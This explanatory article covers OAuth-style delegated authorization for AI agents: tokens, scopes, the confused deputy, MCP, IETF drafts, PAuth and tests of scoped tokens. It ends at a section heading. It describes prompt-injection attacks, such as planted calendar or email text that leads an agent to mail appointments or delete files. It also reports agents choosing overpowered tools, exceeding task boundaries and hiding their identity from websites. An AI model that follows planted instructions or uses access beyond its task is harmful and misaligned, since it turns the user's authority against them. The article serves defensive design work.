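# OAuth-style delegated authorization for AI agents

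## How OAuth lets a program act for someone

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an online account without sharing the password. People who have let a scheduling app see their work calendar have probably used it. A small group of web developers began work on OAuth in 2006, and the version now in general use, OAuth 2.0, dates from October 2012. OAuth has since become the usual starting point for handling the permissions of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools or websites. To use someone's mail or bank account, an agent needs authority from its principal, the person or organization it acts for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, builds on OAuth, as does a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for tokens that tie an agent to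 its user.

A travel assistant that plans trips around its user's appointments needs to read one calendar. Assume for now that it is an ordinary app with no language model. Without OAuth, the user would have to give it the account password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this causes. The app has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets access to the whole account, because a password can't limit it to the calendar or to a set period. The user can't cut off one app without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. Anyone who breaks into the app gets the password and everything it protects. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the next version, adds that people reuse passwords, so the damage can spread to unrelated services.

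### Four roles and a detour through the browser

OAuth replaces the shared password with a separate credential for each program. Hardt defines four roles. The resource owner is the person who can grant access, here the user and principal. The client is the program that asks for access, here the travel assistant. The authorization server signs the user in, obtains consent and issues the credential, an access token. The resource server holds the calendar and checks the token. One company may run both servers.

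Beforehand, the assistant's developer registers it with the authorization server, gives a web address to which users should return, and receives a client identifier. If the assistant runs on the developer's own web server, it typically also gets a secret with which to prove its identity. The main procedure, the authorization-code flow, then goes like this:

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The request carries the client identifier, the access it needs (reading the calendar), the return address, and a value that the assistant will check when the browser comes back.
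2. The authorization server signs the user in and asks whether to allow the request. The user types the password here and nowhere else.
3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser to the return address with an authorization code attached. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server, outside the browser, and proves its own identity at the same time.
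5. The server checks the assistant's identity, the code and the return address. If they match, it replies with an access token.

From then on the assistant attaches the token to each request for calendar data, and the calendar server checks it before answering.

OAuth sends a code through the browser instead of the token because web addresses end up in browser histories and logs. A code exposed this way is of little use to someone who cannot also pass as the assistant. Phone and desktop apps are harder to protect, because anyone with a copy of the app can extract a secret built into it. For such clients, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) requires PKCE. The client invents a random value for each attempt, sends only a hash of it (a scrambled form that nobody can reverse) in step 1, and reveals the original in step 4, so someone who steals only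 the code cannot exchange it for a token. The document also forbids an option in the 2012 standard that let a client collect the user's password and trade it for a token, partly because it trains people to type passwords in the wrong places.

### What a token permits, and for how long

Each token has a scope, which is one or more labels for kinds of access. The authorization server's operator chooses the labels, so one calendar service might use "calendar.read" and another something quite different. The server may grant less access than the client requested, but must then tell the client what it granted. If the assistant tries to delete an appointment with a read-only token, the calendar server refuses and returns an "insufficient_scope" error. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard on bearer tokens, defines this error. It also advises against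 showing scope labels to users, because the labels are intended for programs. The user therefore agrees to a description of the label that someone wrote for the consent screen.

Access tokens also expire. Jones and Hardt recommend a lifetime of an hour or less for the common kind. So that the user doesn't have to approve access again every hour, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the calendar server, so fewer parties handle it. A single approval can therefore allow access long after the user has closed the browser. This is a large part of OAuth's appeal for software that works unattended, but it is also a reason to worry about what the user approved.

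A client can end access early by sending its token back to the authorization server. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, specify an address for this, which an app might use when its user uninstalls it. The server invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, other tokens based on the same consent. Users can also withdraw consent themselves, without changing their password or affecting any other app. How quickly the withdrawal takes effect depends on the token's design. Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the calendar server checks with the authorization server at every request. Others contain the permissions themselves, so the calendar server can decide without contacting the authorization server. These tokens are given short lifetimes because they keep working until they expire, unless the operator builds an extra channel to report revocations.

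### Stolen tokens

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash. Tokens can leak through bugs in encryption software or web servers. The client also has to show its token to every resource server it uses, and a malicious server could try the token at others. The authorization server can mark a token as valid at only one resource server, but Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) report in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that many operators have found this too cumbersome.

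To protect against stolen tokens, the authorization server can tie a token to a cryptographic key. The client generates a public and a private key and keeps the private one to itself. When it asks for a token, it signs a short statement with the private key and includes the public key, and the authorization server binds the token to that public key. The client then signs a new statement for every request it makes with the token. The statement covers the type of request (roughly, reading or writing), the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The resource server checks that the signature matches the key bound to the token and that the details match the request. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce the signature. An attacker who has also copied an old statement can reuse it only for the same kind of request to the same address, for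 a short time, and a server that keeps track of the identifiers can reject that reuse too.

Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside the client can use the key without stealing it. They think there is most likely "no feasible defense" at this level except keeping such code out. They had in mind scripts that attackers inject into web pages. The basic signature also doesn't cover the body of the request. It is good evidence that the sender holds the right key, but not that the user would have wanted the request.

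### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Security researchers were thinking about delegated authority long before the web. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. The idea goes back to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which ran many people's programs side by side. In a design from 1966, every running computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and stated whether the computation could read it, write to it, or execute it. A program reached an object by giving the entry's position in the list, so it could not even refer to an object missing from the list.

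The classic argument for building systems this way comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and the staff gave it a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could save them there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

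Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds none of them adequate. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code, and some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new one. It galled Hardy that the output code had been correct when written and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

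The problem, in his view, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. This is why it is called a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, which worked until some programs needed more than two. Capabilities avoid the problem because the compiler holds one for the statistics file and the user passes it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file cannot pass the compiler a capability for it.

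A bearer token resembles a capability in that anyone who holds it can use it. (A key-bound token does not, since the holder also needs the key.) But an OAuth scope usually names a class of actions, such as changing calendar entries, while a capability names one object and the right to it. In OAuth, the object is named separately, in the address of the request. This is very close to the arrangement Hardy blamed, in which one mechanism tells the program which file to write and another authorizes the writing. If the travel assistant can change the calendar and takes an appointment's identifier from a stranger's message, the stranger gains the use of the user's authority over that appointment. OAuth allows narrower tokens, and the security guidance from Lodderstedt and colleagues recommends limiting each token to particular resources and actions, so the gap is partly due to habit. However, the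 difference is not only in how broad the permissions are. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and conventional access control are fundamentally different.

### A client that decides as it runs

OAuth suits a client whose code determines in advance what it will do with its access. An ordinary travel assistant reads the calendar, finds the free days and searches for flights, in that order, because its programmers wrote it that way. OAuth doesn't involve inspecting that code, and a dishonest developer can already misuse a token. But a user who trusts the developer can roughly predict what the client will do after they click "allow".

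Suppose the assistant is an AI agent, and its user has let it read the calendar and send mail. The language model reads the request and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so neither the user nor the developer knows the steps in advance. The model also reads whatever text it comes across on the way. If a stranger sends an invitation whose description contains an instruction to mail the month's appointments to a certain address, the model may do it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

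Every check described so far would pass. The tokens are genuine and unexpired, their scopes cover both actions, and the agent signs the requests with its own key. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), whose authors work for a company that sells security software for agents, classes this as a confused deputy attack: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This case is harder than the compiler's. Tymshare's programmers knew which authority each line of their code was supposed to use and lacked only a way to express it. An agent has no such lines, because the user's request and the stranger's sentence both reach the model as text, and the model determines how to act on them. Capabilities would still help, since an agent without one for sending mail could not send any, but they cannot prevent the misuse of a capability that the agent needs for its job.

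Hardt and colleagues count it as a simplification that the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a token, so the resource server only has to validate that token. An agent, however, makes the choice that deserves scrutiny after the token has been issued. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe five kinds of attacker, who variously run malicious sites and clients, control the network, read the messages of the authorization flow, or get hold of a token. None of the five leaves the tokens alone and misleads an honest client through what it reads, although the guidance tells implementers to consider any other attackers their own setting may contain.

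In September 2026, Flanagan reports, the working group that maintains OAuth began a series of meetings on whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold, partly because software agents now act with less direct human involvement. Dantuluri and Sundi propose a demanding test for the results of such work. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. The test is sensible, but an agent with general permission to read its user's calendar and send mail could pass it and still mail the user's appointments to a stranger.

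## Proving which agent is acting and for whom

The easiest way to give an agent access to an account is impersonation, where the agent passes as its user. The user hands over a personal access token, or lets the agent work in a browser where the user has already signed in. The service then receives the same credential whether the user or the agent is acting. If forty emails go out overnight, the mail provider's logs don't show which of them sent the emails. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the service can see both the agent and the user it acts for.

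Impersonation can do harm even without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's login. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard note that it did not use all the available information. The physician overlooks the note. If the portal's operators had known a text-only agent was signing in, they could have had a person review the video.

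South and colleagues argue that a third party such as the portal should be able to verify three facts: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the actions in question. Ordinary OAuth partly establishes the last two, since the authorization server can identify who consented, which client requested access and what scope that client received. But a client can be any program, and nothing in the basic standard marks it as an AI agent or describes what that agent is unable to do.

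### The user's token, the agent's token and the link between them

South and colleagues start from OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth so that a service can confirm who has signed in. An OpenID provider, often a large company such as Google, checks the user's identity and issues a signed ID token containing information about the user. Most people know this as the "sign in with Google" button. The proposal leaves the ID token unchanged and adds two more tokens.

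The user signs in and registers the agent with the provider. A vendor could do this in the background when someone creates a new assistant. The agent then has an agent-ID token, which contains at least a unique identifier. The token can also contain documentation, the agent's capabilities and limitations, and its relationships to other AI systems. In the telemedicine case, it would include "text only".

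The user then signs a delegation token, which authorizes the agent to act for the user. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a hash of each. Any change to a token changes its hash, so nobody can move the user's permission to a different agent or secretly rewrite the agent's description. The delegation token also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. The user can add an address for logs and a summary of the agent's goal, which might help a service direct the agent to the right page.

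When the travel assistant presents these tokens to an airline, the airline's server checks that the user's signature on the delegation token is valid, that the ID token is valid, and that the agent-ID token was properly issued. It also checks that the delegation token refers to those two tokens and has not expired or been revoked. It compares the booking with the user's limits only after these checks pass. If the delegation token contains only hashes, the agent must also supply the other two tokens, or the airline must get them from the provider.

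It is not clear where the user's signature would come from. People who sign in through OpenID Connect don't normally have their own signing keys, because the provider signs their ID tokens. In the paper's main text the user signs the delegation token, but in an appendix the provider issues it. A provider that can sign for its users could also authorize an agent without their knowledge.

Copied tokens are another difficulty. The appendix on threats draws on work by Chan and colleagues, who worried that people might alter an agent's ID, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. Signing the tokens deals with alteration and forgery, but it doesn't stop someone from copying a genuine set of tokens and presenting it from another agent. Chan and colleagues suggested a signature that covers both the ID and the system's output, but then even a harmless edit to the output invalidates the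 signature. Tying the tokens to a key that the agent must use for each request, as some OAuth deployments already do, would probably be more practical.

South and colleagues did not build or measure any of this. Their appendices contain further designs, including one in which agents registered with different providers check each other's credentials. They also present four scenarios: an agent that browses the web, one that reads company data, one that runs commands on a remote computer, and a pair that work together. These scenarios describe how the system ought to behave, although the conclusion refers to "real-world use cases". The paper has no data on how long the checks take or whether users understand what they are signing.

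### Repeated sign-ins, tracking and a lighter alternative

South and colleagues raise several objections to their own design. The user may have to sign in separately for every service the agent uses, as people do when setting up a new email program. An agent could skip the full procedure and present only its delegation token, but the service would have weaker assurance that the token is current and genuine. The OpenID provider would also see each sign-in and could piece together what someone's agents do across many services. Providers can give each service a different pseudonym for the same user, which makes it harder for the services to link their records of that user, but this adds complexity to an already complex system.

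The main alternative is Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). An issuer signs a set of claims about a person or an agent, and the holder presents them directly to whoever needs to check them. The holder can reveal only some of the claims, such as the agent's spending limit but not its user's employer. Exchanges don't have to go through a central provider, so no provider can watch them all. However, OpenID Connect has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient, and developers would have to reproduce much of that for Verifiable Credentials. South and colleagues favour putting a Verifiable Credential inside the agent-ID token, so that services that cannot read the credential can still accept the token. This seems a sensible way to start, though the provider could still track agents.

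South and colleagues also argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need for the legal doctrine of apparent authority. Under that doctrine, a principal can be liable for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would believe the principal had authorized it, even if the principal never did. This spares outsiders from investigating every agent they deal with. With verifiable delegation, a service could check an AI agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. The paper likens this to the security procedures that parties can agree on under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. If one party skips such a procedure and so misses an error, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. The argument is plausible for an agent that exceeds a limit written in its token. The paper's example of Air Canada fits less well. The airline denied responsibility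 for information from the chatbot on its website, and a Canadian tribunal ruled against it because the chatbot was part of the airline's own systems. A delegation token would have done little to help, because nobody doubted whose chatbot it was.

### What services can see today

When South and colleagues wrote, they thought the Model Context Protocol (MCP) offered communication and optional access controls but not broader identity management. MCP has since moved towards their starting point. Its *Authorization* specification, revised in July 2026, builds on OAuth 2.1. The MCP server, which offers the tools, is the resource server, and the program that connects the agent to it is the client. When the client requests a token, it must name the server it wants to use, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. This protects against malicious servers as long as the other servers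 follow the rules. However, the tokens are still bearer tokens, and authorization is optional in MCP. Tools that run as programs on the user's machine are supposed to get their credentials from their environment instead.

An agent may encounter a new server mid-task, before its developer has had a chance to register it with the authorization server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) first addressed this with automatic registration, which gives the client a different identifier at each authorization server. MCP's maintainers now discourage this and prefer to use a web address as the client identifier. The developer publishes the client's details at that address, and the client can use the same address everywhere. But the address typically identifies a product, so many users' copies of one assistant may share it.

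An access token can also name the agent and the user separately. The OAuth standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, describes how a client can trade one token for another at the authorization server. It supports both impersonation and delegation. For delegation, the new token can have an "act" field, short for actor, alongside the usual "sub" field, short for subject. If the travel assistant acts for a user called Dana, part of the token might look like this:

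```json
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-agent-17"
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" identifies Dana, the calendar's owner, and the "sub" inside "act" identifies the agent making the request. If the server leaves out "act", the token may identify only Dana to the calendar service, as with the overnight emails. If "act" is included, the service can log both Dana and the agent, or refuse the agent something it would allow Dana. The field doesn't identify the actor as an AI agent or describe what Dana wanted done.

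*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in the "client_id" field and the user in the "sub" field, and requires resource servers to take both into account. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Its six authors, who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, propose no new protocol. They treat an agent as a workload, a cloud engineering term for running software that has to identify itself to other software.

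Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Before issuing or renewing the credential, an organization's systems can check which software is running and where. The agent proves its identity with this credential when it exchanges an authorization code for an access token, whereas an ordinary app might use a fixed secret. This gives the service better evidence of which agent is acting than a name in a log, which is only as reliable as the process that recorded it.

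The draft also forbids giving the language model any credentials. The model proposes an action, and the conventional program around it attaches the token and sends the request. Someone who plants text in an email can't trick the model into revealing a token, because the model has never seen one. But the planted text can still lead the model to propose a harmful action, and the program may attach a valid token to it. Bu (2026), in a mailing-list comment on the draft, supported clearly separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses credentials. The second part could then enforce a narrower policy even if an attacker had misled the first.

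By September 2026, WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has taken on the work, but the text is still some way from being a finished standard.

### Extend OAuth or start again

The OAuth working group has had trouble deciding which proposals to read. Before its meeting on 1 June 2026, participant George Fletcher asked the AI model Claude to find drafts on agents and delegation. Claude found 32 from the previous six months, seven of which dealt with the mechanics of delegation. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record several complaints that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

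Pieter Kasselman said that work on existing OAuth deployments could help people within months, while replacing infrastructure might take nearly a decade. He wanted to keep extending OAuth and filling gaps in the near term, but allowed that it might eventually need a bigger overhaul. Dick Hardt, who wrote the 2012 standard, thought that "OAuth doesn't have the right foundation for what we need". He didn't want everyone to abandon it, though, and said that helping deployments that needed only a little more was useful. Fletcher wanted something more capable than the "sub" and "act" fields, preferably in layers so that simple cases could stay simple.

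IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which sides with the Kasselman draft, argues more bluntly for extending existing standards: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." It argues that OAuth and the workload-identity standards already work at enormous scale, while people writing new agent proposals keep reinventing token formats and other basics.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes an alternative in which every running agent has its own signing key and an identifier that anyone can verify, and signs every request. The agent doesn't need to register with a service before its first request. The user chooses a "person server", which vouches for the user, handles consent and records what the agent does. If a service needs more than an identity, it replies with a signed statement of the access required. The agent takes this to the person server and receives a token tied to its key.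 If the service has its own policy server, the person server deals with that server on the agent's behalf. A service can also simply check the agent's signature and decide for itself whether to grant access.

One of Hardt's arguments against extending OAuth is now somewhat weaker. He cites MCP, which needed automatic registration and so gave an agent a different identifier at each server. But MCP's maintainers were already discouraging automatic registration by July, two months before the latest version of his draft. His objection to bearer tokens also applies more to MCP than to OAuth as a whole, since OAuth has supported key-bound tokens for years, and he recommends them for existing deployments.

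His argument is stronger for agents that deal with services they have no prior relationship with. Workload identity generally operates within one enterprise's trust domain. To go beyond it, Kasselman and colleagues have the agent exchange its token for a grant that another organization's authorization server will accept, which works only if that server has reason to trust the issuer. A company can arrange this trust among the services it buys, but it is harder to see who would arrange it for a person whose agent has just found a small hotel's booking system. AAuth lets any person server vouch for someone to any service without prior arrangement, but the hotel would still have to decide how much to trust a person server it had never dealt with.

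AAuth would also give services less information than South and colleagues ask for in one respect. In its three arrangements that involve a person server, no token the service reads contains the agent's identifier. The hotel would know whose agent was booking, but not which of that person's agents it was, and would depend on the person server for anything further. This may be enough for the hotel if it only wants to know whom to bill. But it makes the person server a tempting target, as Hardt acknowledges, and the person server could watch a user's agents much as the OpenID provider could in the earlier design.

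No working group had adopted AAuth by early November 2026. The latest version, an individual draft dated 25 September, lists implementations in .NET, Python and Java as exploratory. In June, Hardt reported three deployments and four more on the way, but said he wasn't sure the proposal had traction yet. IETF charter text for the OAuth group lists "new mechanisms or/and extensions" for agents acting on users' behalf, which would leave room for either AAuth or extensions to OAuth. For a company whose agents mostly use its own systems, extending OAuth looks like the better choice now, because the components exist and its engineers already run many of them.

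### Agents that use the browser

All of these schemes depend on the agent asking for a token. An agent that operates a browser may never need one. When a user signs in to a website, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats requests with that cookie as the user's. If an agent clicks and types in the same browser, the site receives the same cookie. No authorization server limits the agent to a scope, and the site has no separate identifier for the agent to record in its logs. An agent with a read-only calendar token could still delete an appointment through the calendar's web page.

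South and colleagues describe a web browsing scenario in which websites check an agent's credential when it signs in or tries to pay, and block payments above the user's limit. This requires the website to ask for the credential and the agent to present it. To arrange this, they suggest using robots.txt, a file in which websites tell automated visitors where they may go. A new "AgentBot" entry could direct agents to a separate entry point where they would show their credentials. But robots.txt has no legal force, and South and colleagues acknowledge that it is a guide rather than a rule. They also reject the simpler idea of naming the user in the line of text a browser sends to identify itself, because a website has no good way to verify it.

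A website's owner can try to detect automated clicking or ask for the password again before a large payment, but neither provides evidence of who the agent is or what its user permitted. There is also an incentive to hide agents, because a site may block a declared agent or offer it less, while an agent that uses the user's session gets all of the user's access. Websites could reduce this incentive by giving declared agents reliable access. Until they do, a cautious user can at least run the agent in a separate browser profile and, where the service allows it, sign it in to its own account with access to only what it needs.

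## Deciding what the agent may do

A service must check what the user has allowed, as well as which agent is acting and for whom. South and colleagues distinguish two ways to set these limits. Task scoping specifies which actions or workflows an agent may carry out, which can be as broad as drafting a financial report or as narrow as creating one database entry. Resource scoping specifies which data, tools and services the agent may use or change. The two overlap, since an agent that can't open the accounts can't draft the report, but ordinary software can enforce resource limits much more easily than task limits.

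Resources are mostly discrete, so people can list and group them. If a policy makes a directory read-only for an agent, the operating system can refuse every attempt to write there without knowing why the agent tried. But to enforce an instruction like "draft a financial report and do nothing else", software would have to judge whether opening a particular spreadsheet was part of the drafting. South and colleagues therefore enforce resource limits and treat task instructions as guidance for the model. The limits hold even if someone tricks the model, and they fit the access controls that organizations already run. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a later paper on delegation to agents, also describes limiting resources as more tractable than constraining everything an agent might do.

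A resource limit does not distinguish between good and bad uses of the same resource. An agent with permission to edit a customer list can correct an address or delete half the customers. But relying on the model to use only the access it needs, instead of setting a limit, would be risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

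### From a sentence to a policy

Formal languages for writing access policies have existed for years, but most people will never learn one. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in plain language and let a language model translate them into a formal policy. In their example, the user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. The model produces a policy that lists the projectAlpha resources and explicitly denies access to "financials2023". The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Conventional software then enforces the approved policy, so enforcement doesn't depend on how a model would interpret the original sentence.

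South and colleagues admit that the translation can go wrong. Terms such as "sensitive data" depend on context, and here the model would have to guess whether an invoices folder inside projectAlpha counts as financial. The user may miss a subtle mistake, especially in a long policy. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the translating model write a broader policy than the user wanted. Policies also go out of date. If a coworker later puts a "financials2024" folder inside a permitted directory, a rule that denies only "financials2023" won't protect it. When the resources belong to another company, the user depends on that company to enforce the policy. South and colleagues leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work.

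Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, measured a similar translation for computer networks. They wrote 450 requests like those employees send to an IT help desk and had 17 models turn each into a rule allowing or denying access to a service. A rule counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%. The best model, GPT-4.1, got every rule right when the request contained the exact identifiers of the user and the service, and 94.7% right when the request only implied what was needed, as in "gitlab is not working". The weakest model's accuracy fell from 52.7% on the first kind of request to 6.0% on the second. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so these figures probably understate what is possible. But each request needed only one rule, which is easier than the projectAlpha policy, and Wessner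 and colleagues still have the owners of the affected services confirm every change.

Software can make the review easier. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that writes each extracted rule back as an English sentence, then uses a separate model call to check whether the original text supports it. A person reviews the rules that fail. The system sent 10.5% of sentences to review and caught 26 of 31 errors. This leaves people much less to review, but a reviewer who looked only at the flagged sentences would have missed the other five errors.

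Another option is to infer the permissions from the task, so that the user doesn't have to describe them. *CAPMAS* (2026) trains a small model to pick the tools a request needs from a catalogue of 3,176, and the model picks exactly the right set for about 91% of synthetic requests. File permissions seem to be harder. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to read a task and set the read, write and execute permissions for the files involved. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), their study found that even frontier models can withhold access the task needs while granting access it doesn't. Telling a model to be stricter would not fix this, because it would probably withhold even more of the access the task needs.

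### "$100 to Bob"

Even a system that perfectly translates a user's request into permissions can only choose from those the service offers. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. With ordinary OAuth scopes, the bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent can send any amount to anyone. A narrower scope, such as transfers of up to $500, would still let it send $499. Scopes for reading have the same problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task involves, who may receive their contents, or that access should end when the task does.

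OAuth has an extension for this purpose. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), let a client send a structured description of what it wants to do. For the transfer to Bob, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" },
  "creditorName": "Bob"
}
```

The authorization server shows these details to the user and, if the user agrees, issues a token for this payment. OAuth can therefore express "$100 to Bob" if the bank supports the extension. Sharma and colleagues object that every call would need its own permission, so the user would in effect have to confirm each step. This seems overstated for payments known in advance, because a client can describe several in one request. The objection is much stronger when nobody knows the amount yet. If the user asks the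 agent to pay a quarter of a balance, the agent has to look up the balance before anyone can fill in the "amount" field.

The extension also leaves each service to define its own types of request, and there is no standard way to tell whether one request is for more access than another. A client has to learn the types through a separate arrangement, which is awkward for an agent that discovers a service mid-task. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for clients to look up the types and find out when a request lacks necessary details.

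### Checking each call against the task

Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth, in which the user authorizes a task and each server works out which calls the task requires. Their main example is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

1. The user reviews and signs the text of the task. The agent forwards it to both banks and can't change it without invalidating the signature.
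2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program, which Chase never runs. Conventional software extracts from it a description of the call that Chase should expect, known as a slice. Here the slice is a transfer to the user's Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four. Citi derives its own slice, a request for the balance.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $400 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and where it came from.
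4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4, and compares the result and the recipient with the request. They match, so the payment goes through.

If the agent tries to send $101, or $100 to someone else, Chase asks the user first. The banks don't have to trust the agent, because it can't forge an envelope. They use a language model only for the translation, and that model has no access to emails or web pages, where a stranger could plant instructions. Rich Authorization Requests lack these envelopes. A service could define a request type that contains a formula, but Chase would still need evidence that the agent had reported the true balance.

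PAuth can also enforce conditions across services. In one shopping task, the user wants the cheapest item under $80. Before paying, the bank checks signed records from the shop to confirm that the item was within budget, the agent added it to the cart, and the payment equals the cart's total.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on simulated banking, messaging, office, travel and shopping services. It accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. When PAuth blocks a call, it asks the user, so an attack could still succeed if the user approved it. The perfect score on ordinary tasks also depends on the researchers' rewording. With the original wording, PAuth accepted only 71 without asking the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to information stored elsewhere.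 For example, one asked the agent to update the rent payment without giving the new amount, so the researchers added it.

Real requests often look more like the originals. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents usually guess rather than fail when a request lacks details, and that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. With PAuth, the agent would ask the user in many of these cases, which is an improvement, but it would also interrupt the user more than the headline result suggests.

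PAuth also depends on each server translating the task correctly. The four models in the test made no mistakes, although three were given only part of the test. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would usually block a legitimate call, because a random error is very unlikely to produce an attacker's account number. This is convincing for attacks, but less so for misunderstandings that the agent and the server share. If the user has a statement balance and a current balance, the agent's and the server's models might both pick the wrong one, and the payment would pass every check.

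PAuth also reduces the user's privacy, because each server must read the whole request to check a call against it. In the example, Chase also learns the Citi balance. If the user had asked the agent to book a medical appointment in the same request, Chase would see that too. Services that don't want to adopt PAuth could sit behind a trusted proxy that makes the checks and holds ordinary OAuth tokens, but then security depends on the proxy.

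### What enforcement achieves when the scope is right

Simpler limits can still prevent a lot of damage. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested them on five small local models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. For example, a model might be asked to summarize a report and then read planted text with an instruction to delete the file. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted the same request under different tokens, resetting the simulated service each time. A language model may respond differently on each run, so if each token had been tested with a new response, a safer result might have been due to luck.

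With a broad token, which had no limits on actions or resources, the service carried out harmful requests in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. It carried out none with a scoped token, which allowed only the actions and resources the task needed. The models were equally compromised in both conditions. Together, the five models chose 2,054 requests outside the task's scope, and the service executed 1,649 of them under the broad token. Tying the scoped token to a key made no further difference, as expected in a test with no token theft.

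The score of zero shows only that the enforcement worked. Hagverdiyev defined harm as executing a request outside the scope, so any service that enforced the scope correctly had to score zero. The researchers also wrote the scopes themselves, so the result doesn't show that a user or a model could have chosen the right ones. It also doesn't show that the permitted actions were harmless. Hagverdiyev is clear about these limits and presents the main contribution as separating a model's bad decision from its consequences.

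The scoped tokens didn't block any legitimate requests in the main experiment. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but the experiment didn't check whether they finished the task. In a separate test on six tasks, the benchmark recorded successful attacks in 11 of 24 runs with broad access and in none of 24 with scoped access. The agent completed its task in only five runs with broad access and six with scoped access, so the test is weak evidence about useful work. Larger models might follow planted instructions less often, in which case fewer attacks would succeed with broad tokens and scoping would help less.

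### When no permission is the smallest

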